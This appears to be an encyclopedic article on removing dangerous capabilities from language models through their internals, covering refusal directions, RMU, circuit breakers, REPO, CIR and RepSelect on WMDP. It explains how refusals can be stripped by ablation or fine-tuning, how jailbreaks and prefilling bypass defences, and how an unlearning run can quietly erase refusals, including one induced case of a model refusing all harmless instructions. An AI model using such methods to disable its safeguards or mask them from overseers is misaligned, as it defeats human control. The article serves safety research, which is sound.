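# White-box capability restriction: using knowledge of model internals to remove or limit dangerous capabilities

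## What it means to restrict a capability from inside a model

White-box capability restriction is a family of methods for stopping an AI model from doing one dangerous thing, such as helping someone make a pathogen, while leaving its other abilities alone. "White-box" means the person applying the method can see and change the numbers inside the model. A filter that screens prompts and answers doesn't need this access. The target capability is the knowledge or skill that the developer wants the model not to have, or not to use.

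Language models pick up hazardous knowledge from the scientific text and computer code they are trained on. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in the model. White-box methods use an understanding of the model's internals to try to remove or limit the knowledge itself.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it on, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

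$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" three words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a grid of weights to get a much longer list, passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second grid to return to the original size. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in the MLPs, which makes them a natural place to edit. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

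A restriction can permanently change a model's weights, or it can monitor and alter activations as the model runs. Training produces the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular prompt.

### Reading and ablating a direction

Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which the strength of some concept or behaviour varies. A feature is a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers can find a direction by averaging the activations over texts that have a property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. They can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

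Suppose a toy residual stream has three numbers instead of thousands, and its value at some token is (2, 1, 3). Suppose also that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, tracks virology. We read the direction by multiplying it with the stream entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2, so virology is present with strength 2. We ablate it by subtracting 2 times the direction from the stream, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). Reading the direction again gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and a later layer that reads along this direction also gets 0.

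Now suppose vaccine design lies along (1, 0, 0). The ablation reduces its strength from 2 to 0.8, a 60% loss, because its direction overlaps with the ablated one. This is collateral damage, the loss of abilities that were meant to stay. Overlap may be common in real models because, according to a widely held hypothesis, they store more features than their vectors have dimensions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a small artificial network in which a linear edit that removes one attribute's direction also completely removes another's.

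Treating concepts as straight directions is an approximation. Barez and colleagues list cases where it fails, and warn that a direction which steers a behaviour may be one of several structures that produce it. A reading of zero along one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the concept.

### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a current example of the usual approach. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. Reflection filtered the training data, chiefly to remove duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and left filters tailored to individual harms for later. It then trained Beam to refuse, using an automated judge that rewarded the model for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. In Reflection's tests, the finished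 model turned away 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

That reward depends only on the reply, so it does not push the model to erase what it learned about biology. Beam does know biology, and it scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test where 33% is enough to beat the median expert. The questions concern routine laboratory work, and Reflection judges that Beam adds no material biological risk beyond that of comparable open models. But the refusals are separate from the knowledge, so someone who wants the knowledge only has to remove the refusals.

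Removing a model's refusals can take little effort. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one direction, and that ablating it made the models answer harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal. The practical problem is the same whether there is one direction or several. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), who also work at Reflection, note that a short round of further training (fine-tuning) or a single directional edit can strip refusal, because the capabilities underneath stay in the weights.

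### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a model from showing a capability but leaves what the capability depends on in the weights. Removal eliminates what it depends on, so that regaining the capability takes about as much effort as learning it from scratch. Refusal training is a form of suppression. Methods that aim at removal are harder to classify, because they may only achieve suppression.

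*Hidden not Deleted* describes a network that can stop reporting an attribute while still encoding it. The network's first half compresses a list of attributes into a short hidden vector, and its second half reconstructs the list. Training only the second half to stop reporting attribute B, while still reporting the others, makes the output for B small. The first half still writes B into the hidden vector exactly as before, so a small repair may be enough to read it out again. The repair counts as recovery only if the network can again tell inputs that contain B from inputs that do not; a larger output for B is not enough.

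Much of the work in this literature is called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen body of text, the forget set. A second body of text, the retain set, represents the behaviour that must stay the same. *Position* (2026) argues that the term is used too loosely. It holds that an unlearned model should be compared with the model that training would have produced without the forget set, and that merely lowering the probability of certain outputs is a different goal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle stage, in which the internal representation is weaker but partial recovery may still be possible. This addition seems right, since removal can be a matter of degree.

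Retraining without the forget set is a better standard for privacy than for weapons. As *Position* acknowledges, a model that never saw the forget set can still produce similar material if the information survives elsewhere in the training data. That may be acceptable to a person who wants their address deleted, but not to a developer worried about pathogens, which is why the definition of removal above depends on how hard it is to get the capability back. But removal is hard to achieve, and suppression may be enough, depending on who is trying to get around it. *SoK* (2025), another survey, observes that removal often means modifying all of a model's weights, at some risk to its usefulness, and treats suppression as the more pragmatic option.

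### Three kinds of access

A user of a hosted model sends prompts and receives text, and sometimes logits. The restriction has to withstand rephrased questions, jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safeguards) and automated searches for better jailbreaks, but not changes to the weights, which never leave the provider's computers. Suppressing the capability without removing it may therefore be enough. The provider can also check activations while the model runs, and can give vetted researchers an unrestricted version.

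Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. The restriction then has to withstand training as well as prompts, because even innocent-looking data can cause relearning, in which further training brings a capability back. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that the provider can apply unlearning after the customer's training has finished, immediately before serving the model. This requires a fresh round of unlearning for every customised model.

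Anyone who holds the weights, whether by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one, faces none of these controls. They can fine-tune on whatever they like, ablate directions, delete any run-time check and keep trying for as long as their computing budget lasts. Li and colleagues say that their method does not address relearning in open models. No edit can make recovery impossible, since, as Proud and Fram observe, an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch, so a developer can at most make recovery expensive.

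### The goal as a pair of inequalities

Proud and Fram state the aim formally. Start from a model with weights $\theta_0$ and apply an edit, which gives new weights $\theta$. The edit succeeds if

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a \in A(B),\, f \in F} M_f(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))) \le \tau$$

The left-hand condition limits collateral damage. $\Delta U_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss in the abilities that should survive, measured against the original model, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss the developer will accept. For instance, when the target was programming in Perl, Proud and Fram required success rates in Python and Bash to fall by less than 0.10 each.

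The right-hand condition requires the edited model's highest score on the target capability, over all attacks within a budget $B$ and all question formats, to be no more than the threshold $\tau$. $A(B)$ is the set of these attacks, and $a(\theta)$ is the edited model after attack $a$. $F$ is the set of formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and yes-or-no, and $M_f$ is the attacked model's score on the target capability in format $f$. "Cast" means rounding the weights to the precision at which people run the model, which matters because rounding can erase a small edit.

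Either half of the condition is easy to meet alone, the first by doing nothing and the second by wrecking the model. The maximum makes the pair demanding, because a model that shows the capability in even one of twenty formats has failed. Proud and Fram wrote the condition for an attacker who has the weights, and none of the methods they tried met their requirements. The condition also fits the other situations if $A(B)$ is narrowed to prompts alone for an ordinary user, or to prompts plus whatever training the provider permits for a fine-tuning customer. Someone has to choose $\epsilon$, $\tau$ and $B$ by deciding how much damage is tolerable and how determined an attacker to plan for.

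### WMDP, the common yardstick

Most of the research measures the target capability with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024 together with RMU, an unlearning method. WMDP is a public set of 3,668 four-option questions. According to *ICCU* (2026), 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would have defeated the purpose, so the experts who wrote WMDP tested knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the hazardous material. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. A model's accuracy on that private set was close to its accuracy on the public one, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge.

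Scoring is mechanical. The tester looks at the logits for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 65% of the biology questions right before an edit and 35% after it. Guessing yields 25%. The model therefore began 40 points above chance and ended 10 above, and the share of its above-chance performance that it lost is

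$$\frac{65 - 35}{65 - 25} = 0.75$$

Researchers usually compare this with results on a test of general knowledge such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects in the same format. If the MMLU score fell from 60% to 58%, the model lost 2 of its 35 points above chance, or about 6%, which is a good trade judged by test scores alone.

This does not show that three quarters of the hazardous knowledge is gone, partly because 25% may be the wrong floor. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all answered 405 of the biology questions correctly from the options alone. A model that got those 405 right and guessed at the other 868 would score about 49%. An edit that lowers the score to 35% has probably also damaged the model's ability to spot the likely option, which has little to do with pathogens. A score far below 25% would not show that the knowledge is gone either,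 because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must still have some information about which one it is.

WMDP's multiple-choice format also makes models less likely to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on biology. Only one model refused any questions, and it refused 0.6% of them. WMDP is therefore a fair test of the knowledge that remains after refusal training, but a poor guide to how a model responds to requests for help.

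A high score does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous either. Li and colleagues note that a model can know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires. Reflection similarly warns that its molecular biology test does not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or give harmful help in a conversation. Li and colleagues also concede that RMU, which lowers scores by changing only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In the inequality above, a WMDP score covers only one format $f$ and no attacks.

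## Fine-tuning that disrupts a model's representations of a topic

A developer can disrupt a model's representations of a dangerous topic by training on its activations, rather than on its outputs as in refusal training. The developer runs the model on texts about the topic, compares its activations with a chosen target, and adjusts the weights until the two are close. This requires a collection of such texts, but the developer doesn't have to find the neurons or features that hold the knowledge. Researchers still use RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which was introduced with the WMDP benchmark, as the standard baseline.

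### The RMU loss

RMU uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training, and a random vector $u$ of length one. At a chosen layer $\ell$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activation in the model being trained, and $h_0$ is the activation in the frozen copy. $x_f$ is hazardous text from the forget set, and $x_r$ is harmless text from the retain set. The forget term is small when the activation on $x_f$ is close to $c\,u$, a large vector unrelated to the text. The retain term is small when the activation on $x_r$ is close to the frozen copy's. The constant $c$ sets the size of the vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. Li and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200 for the chat model Zephyr-7B but used 300 and 350 for the larger Yi-34B, so both constants need tuning for each model.

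RMU changes only the MLPs in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, because Li and colleagues take the knowledge to be in the MLPs. They found that changing three layers was enough in practice, and it saved enough memory to let them treat a model with 34 billion parameters. After trying every layer from the third to the last as $\ell$, they chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B. The layers after $\ell$ receive a disrupted residual stream, but their weights are unchanged. If some of the hazardous knowledge is in those weights, RMU stops the model from using it without erasing it.

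As a toy example, suppose activations have only two numbers, and the layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights to produce (2, 1) for a forget token. If $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 10, the target is (6, 8). The forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 65, and its gradient with respect to the activation is 2 × (−4, −7) = (−8, −14). If the input vector has length one, a training step of size 0.1 changes the weights so that the activation moves by (0.8, 1.4) to (2.8, 2.4), which lowers the loss to 41.6.

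The same weights also process harmless text. Suppose the input for a retain token also has length one, and its dot product with the forget input is 0.5. The update then moves the retain activation by half as much, (0.4, 0.7). The retain term did not oppose this move because the two copies of the model started out identical, which made the term zero. It is now 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 and affects the next step. With $\alpha$ = 4, it exactly cancels any further drift of the retain activation, while the forget activation moves on to (3.28, 3.24). RMU therefore does some damage to the model's representations of harmless text before it starts training against that damage.

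The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed vector with one redrawn at every step, using a close variant of RMU that adds the vector to the original activation. The fixed vector lowered Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score from 54.4% to 26.5%, while the redrawn vector lowered it only to 53.1%. Vectors drawn evenly from all directions average out to roughly zero, so the updates cancel out and the activations stay close to their original values.

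### From CUT to RMU

RMU simplifies an earlier method, CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning), which appeared in the first release of the WMDP paper. CUT used a more intuitive target, a direction meant to represent not knowing the subject. Li and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the activation for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from the activation for "You are a novice at bioterrorism". They then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text along that direction, so that it would process such text as a novice might.

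Further tests showed that CUT worked because it made the activations much larger, whatever their direction. Random vectors of the same size worked equally well, so Li and colleagues dropped the novice direction in RMU. In Yi-34B, the activations on the biology forget set grew sharply after about 200 training steps, while those on ordinary biology papers stayed about the same. Giving a model a novice's grasp of virology would arguably change what it knows, but that is harder to claim for RMU, which fills the residual stream with a signal that later layers can't use.

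### What RMU does to test scores

For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, it consisted of passages from GitHub that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive hacking content. The WMDP questions themselves were not in the training data. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also assembled harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar texts could teach the model the same material again.

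These are the percentage scores before and after RMU, from the May 2024 version of the paper. Virology and computer security are subjects within MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
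| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU removed 82% to 89% of the above-chance performance in biology and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. This was a large improvement over three older unlearning methods. On Zephyr-7B, the best of them left the biology score at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

The overall MMLU score hides most of the collateral damage, because only a few of its 57 subjects are close to the forget set. Virology scores fell to chance in two of the three models, while college biology scores fell by between one and five points. The damage was therefore concentrated near the target, but those two models would be of little use to a medical student learning introductory virology. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the retain set, since training on Wikipedia articles doesn't teach a model to distinguish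 harmless virology from hazardous virology. They left chemistry out of the forget set because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer one hazardous question in biology and one in cybersecurity. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. With RMU applied, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computation. The test was small, with only two questions, and the same paper found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the WMDP score.

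### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed RMU's idea into a defence against jailbreaks. They targeted harmful replies in general, such as defamation or help with a crime, rather than one field of knowledge. They argued that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful reply, whichever jailbreak prompted it, so training that disrupts those states should work against unanticipated attacks. Representation noising, a related method, aims to make models resistant to later fine-tuning.

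The circuit-breaker loss at training step $t$ out of $T$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{t}{2T}\right)\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_f),\,h_0(x_f))\big) + \alpha\,\tfrac{t}{2T}\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so turning the activation past a right angle does not reduce the loss further. The two losses compare as follows.

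| Part of the loss | RMU | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text | Squared distance from one large random vector | Cosine with the original activation, never below zero |
| Where that term reaches zero | Only at $c\,u$ | Anywhere at a right angle to the original or beyond |
| Harmless text | Squared distance from the original activation | Plain distance from the original activation |
| Balance between the terms | Fixed by $\alpha$ | Starts entirely on harmful text and ends even |
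| What the training changes | MLPs in three layers | Small add-on matrices (low-rank adapters) |

In the toy case, the original activation was (2, 1). An activation of (−1, 2) would bring the first circuit-breaker term to zero, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. RMU's target of (6, 8) would not, because its cosine with (2, 1) is about 0.89. But this difference nearly disappears in a real model. Dang and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given one is within 0.05 of zero at least 98% of the time. After training with their fixed random vector, the measured cosine between new and original activations was 0.11. Both methods therefore make the new activation roughly perpendicular to the original. RMU also fixes the new activation's exact direction and length. Zou and colleagues objected that the length takes extensive tuning,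 and they judged a random target neither necessary nor optimal.

When a model already refuses harmful requests, its activations on those requests represent refusing, so training to disrupt those activations would damage the refusals. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from their harmful examples, kept only the harmful replies, and added examples of refusals to the retain set. As a result, the circuit breaker acts mainly when the refusal has failed.

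They tested two chat models on harmful requests, sent both unmodified and with nine kinds of attack. The average rate of harmful compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, succeeded 95.0% of the time against the original Mistral-7B and 4.9% after fine-tuning. The most successful attack on the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, worked 23.3% of the time. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later bypassed the defence every time with a modified attack on the input vectors, which suggests that the original figures overestimate its robustness. The figures also measure only compliance, not how much knowledge the model retains.

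### Side effects of the target vector

If RMU can push activations toward any sufficiently large vector, the choice of vector might affect the model in other ways. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with directions that represent a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal, each found by training a simple classifier to separate two sets of prompts. The unlearning still worked, but it also shifted the model's behavior on unrelated tasks toward the concept. With a refusal direction as the target, Llama-3-8B refused 100% of a set of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%. With a direction for naming a country's capital, Zephyr-7B's accuracy at naming capitals without instructions rose from 24.6% to 69.0%.

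A random vector mostly had little effect on these behaviours. Refusals of harmless instructions rose by one percentage point in both models tested, and truthfulness scores moved by about two points or less on average. But Mistral-7B's accuracy in labelling positive film-review sentences fell from 89.8% before unlearning to 6.1% afterwards, when it answered neither "positive" nor "negative" in 93.2% of cases. Its accuracy on negative sentences fell by less than two points. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on capitals fell by more than half. It seems that a random vector can break a narrow ability unrelated to weapons, and that a developer wouldn't know which one without testing.

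The models also lost more general knowledge than in the WMDP paper. On Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, the random-vector variant lowered MMLU scores by two to eight points. On the newer Qwen2.5-7B it barely worked, lowering the WMDP score only from 64.4% to 58.8%. The constants that suited one model may have been wrong for another, as Zou and colleagues had complained.

Someone could also exploit the effect deliberately. Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to remove the refusal direction from its activations on the forget set. Its WMDP score fell by 20 points, but its refusal rate on harmful requests also fell, from 98.1% to 1.9%. Anyone who checked only the WMDP and MMLU scores would see a moderately successful unlearning run and miss the loss of refusals. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may mask knowledge instead of erasing it.

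### Matching harmful text to a harmless counterpart

RMU and circuit breakers both leave the model in a state it would never reach in normal use, which helps explain the gibberish. REPO, the method introduced in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), has a more natural target. It uses pairs of continuations to the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless, and trains the model until its activations on the toxic one look like those on the harmless one.

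A small second network, the discriminator, takes the activation at a single token from the last transformer block and estimates whether it came from toxic text. The training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ is the discriminator's error. The minus sign means that the language model learns to increase that error, while the discriminator learns to reduce it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ measures, token by token, how far the model's predictions on the harmless continuation have moved from the original model's. If the final activations on toxic and harmless text were identical, the logits would be identical too, and the model could not continue a toxic passage any more readily than a harmless one.

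Working token by token matters because toxicity often depends on a few words. If the discriminator classified a whole passage from one averaged activation, information about toxicity could remain at the tokens that carry it. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that the token-level version made more localised changes, and that REPO altered neurons deep in the network that are associated with toxicity.

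A test on GPT-2 Small estimated the probability that a reader would call the model's continuations of toxic samples toxic. The average was 0.096 with REPO, 0.153 with RMU, and 0.139 with the better of two methods that train on output probabilities. REPO was also more resistant to fine-tuning and adapted jailbreaks.

These results may not carry over to dangerous knowledge. The study used small models, the largest being Gemma 2B, and one of them, GPT-2 Small, dates from 2019. Toxicity depends mostly on wording, and it is easy to find a polite alternative to a rude continuation of a prompt. It is less clear what the harmless counterpart of a correct laboratory protocol would be. Fooling one small discriminator also doesn't show that the information has been removed, since a different classifier might still separate the two kinds of text.

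### Removing shared components from the update

Another way to reduce collateral damage is to change the update instead of the target. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, started with an experiment on a small Llama model. They compared the weight update that would make the model forget that the capital of France is Paris with the update for the capital of Spain. The Paris update would also weaken the Madrid fact, 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself, and would affect facts about salt and diamonds around 10% as strongly. It would affect the Paris fact in other languages less than it affected the Madrid fact in English: 54% in German, 16% in Russian and only 4% in Portuguese. A developer would therefore need to unlearn in several languages.

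The spillover follows from how training changes an MLP. For one token, the update to a grid of weights is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\; g\, a^{\top}$$

where $a$ is the activation entering the grid, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the grid's output, and $\eta$ is the step size. On some other text, with incoming activation $b$, this update changes the output by $-\eta\, g\,(a \cdot b)$. The damage to the other text is proportional to the dot product of the two activations. And most of an activation is generic. When the model is about to name a capital, its activation reflects that the sentence is in English, that a name comes next and that the name is a city, and very little of it is particular to France.

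CIR removes the generic part before computing the update. Sondej and Yang collect the activations entering each MLP over the forget set and find their mean and their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most. With $\hat m$ as the direction of the mean and $p_i$ as the components, the cleaned activation is

$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

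They remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients by the same procedure, and recompute the components after every pass through the forget set. They use the cleaned activations only to compute the update, while the model itself runs on its ordinary activations.

The toy case shows why this should spare general knowledge. The forget and retain inputs had a dot product of 0.5, so the retain activation moved half as far as the forget activation. If the retain input lies entirely along a common direction, and we subtract that direction from the forget input before computing the update, the cleaned input has a dot product of 0 with the retain input and 0.75 with the original forget input. The update therefore keeps three quarters of its effect on the hazardous token and has none on the harmless one. This leaves no damage for a retain term to repair, and Sondej and Yang report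 that such repairs are slow and require a lot of compute.

They combined CIR with a modified circuit-breaker loss. The original loss lowers a cosine similarity, which can fall because the original signal is gone or because the model has added a large irrelevant vector to it, which is close to what RMU is designed to do. They replaced the cosine with a dot product, which doesn't fall when the added vector is at right angles to the original signal. They also applied the loss to each MLP's output before it joins the residual stream, and found that this improved the trade-off between forgetting and damage by 40%.

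Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, using three short sentences per question as the forget set. They stopped training once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Two older methods, circuit breakers and gradient difference, each lowered WMDP accuracy by no more than one point at that limit, so they let the loss rise by 3% for those two methods. They then fine-tuned each model on related facts and recorded its highest accuracy. CIR reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the better older method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

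The ratio of 80 is less impressive than it sounds because the older method achieved so little. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so that method's lasting reduction was at most a little over one point, and almost any real effect would be many times larger. The absolute figures are more informative. When Sondej and Yang ran CIR without a retain set, accuracy after the fine-tuning was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, well above chance. Results with a retain set were better.

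They suspect that some of the remaining accuracy in cybersecurity comes from guessable questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) on which the attack raised accuracy, and in 1 of the 7 others (14%), but the breakdown covers only these 28 questions.

CIR took one to two seconds per fact on a single graphics processor, so the main obstacle to scaling it up is the data. A realistic forget set would need orders of magnitude more facts than these tests used. Sondej and Yang note that the existing collections consist mostly of harmless text, that experts would have to write better ones, and that publishing those would be a security risk. CIR also assumes that whatever is common across texts is irrelevant. That assumption is plausible for rare facts about a virus but fails for a tendency such as deceptiveness, which may show up in many texts.

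### Softer removal and a test on tendencies

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) revised the method and gave more direct evidence for its reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 components of the biology forget set also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in activations on harmless text. Translated into words, those components corresponded to general terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and common words such as "the". The minor components responded to specific hazardous content. Older unlearning methods concentrated their changes in the top components, which later fine-tuning restores most easily.

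RepSelect weakens the main components instead of deleting them:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The $v_i$ are the $k$ strongest components of the weight gradient on the forget set, where $k$ is 512 by default, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of $v_i$. The weakest of these components keeps its full contribution, and one ten times as strong keeps a tenth of its own. Sondej and colleagues also train a temporary adapter on the forget set before computing the update, so that the model produces the unwanted behaviour while the method measures it.

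RepSelect was compared with RMU and four other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The experiments tried to remove three kinds of knowledge and two tendencies, sycophancy and support for animal abuse. After further training, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best older method, and MMLU scores stayed within one or two points of the original.

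All the methods had to stop at the same very low level of damage to performance on ordinary text, and at that level the older ones barely reduced hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, even before the further training. The comparison shows that RepSelect causes more forgetting for a small amount of damage. It is less informative about RMU as Li and colleagues used it, because they sacrificed virology knowledge to lower the score. On animal abuse, the older methods matched RepSelect before the further training but then lost all of the effect. The success on tendencies is an advance on CIR, but it depends heavily on the temporary adapter, and every harmful example in these tests had a harmless counterpart in a similar context.

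## Finding and editing the features, neurons and weights behind a capability

RMU and its successors train the model on texts about a dangerous topic and let training determine how the weights change. A developer could instead find the part of the model that a capability depends on and edit only that part. This should do less damage to other capabilities, and it should be easier to check because the developer knows what changed and why. The work has two steps, locating and editing, and success at locating doesn't guarantee success at editing.

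### Locating a capability

The main methods differ in what they need and in how a researcher can check that they have found a cause.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Causal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means and probes | Activations on texts with and without some property | A direction | Ablate the direction and see whether behaviour changes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations on a large amount of unlabelled text | A dictionary of features, with a strength for each at every token | Ablate or clamp a feature |
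| Neuron attribution | A prompt and a number to explain, such as the logit of the right answer | An estimated contribution for each neuron | Switch off the top neurons and measure the number again |
| Activation patching | Two prompts with different answers | The effect of each component on the answer | Built in, because the method changes activations |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights, sometimes with sample text | Simpler parts that add up to the weights | Delete a part and rerun the model |

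A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts a label from the activations at one layer. Logistic regression computes the label's probability as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The learned weights $w$ form a direction, much as the difference between two averages does. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but the researcher still has to ablate the direction to test whether the model uses it.

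A sparse autoencoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $f_i$, most of them zero or close to it, and rebuilds the activation as $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. It is trained without labels, so researchers have to work out which features concern the dangerous topic. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, counted how often each feature fired on hazardous biology texts and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features whose firing rate on Wikipedia exceeded about 1% and, of the rest, kept those that fired most often on the hazardous texts. Researchers can also convert a feature's direction into logits to see which tokens it promotes. For example, a feature that promotes "putt", "fairway" and "caddie" probably concerns golf.

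Neuron attribution relies on the fact that each MLP neuron adds its activation $a_i$ times a fixed vector $v_i$ to the residual stream. To estimate the neuron's contribution to some number $m$, a researcher multiplies the activation by the gradient:

$$\text{contribution}_i \approx a_i \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

If the activation is 3 and the gradient is 0.5, switching the neuron off should lower $m$ by about 1.5. One backward pass gives this estimate for every neuron. The estimate needs checking because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and switching a neuron off may be a large one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a gradient-based pipeline for tracing computations through neurons and found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

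Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to measure its effect on the output. Suppose one prompt names a basketball player and the other a baseball player. The logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "baseball" is 4 in the first run and −2 in the second. If copying one layer's activation from the first run into the second raises the difference to 1, patching that layer has restored 3 of the 6 points separating the runs. Causal tracing is an early form of patching. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, and path patching isolates the route between two particular components.

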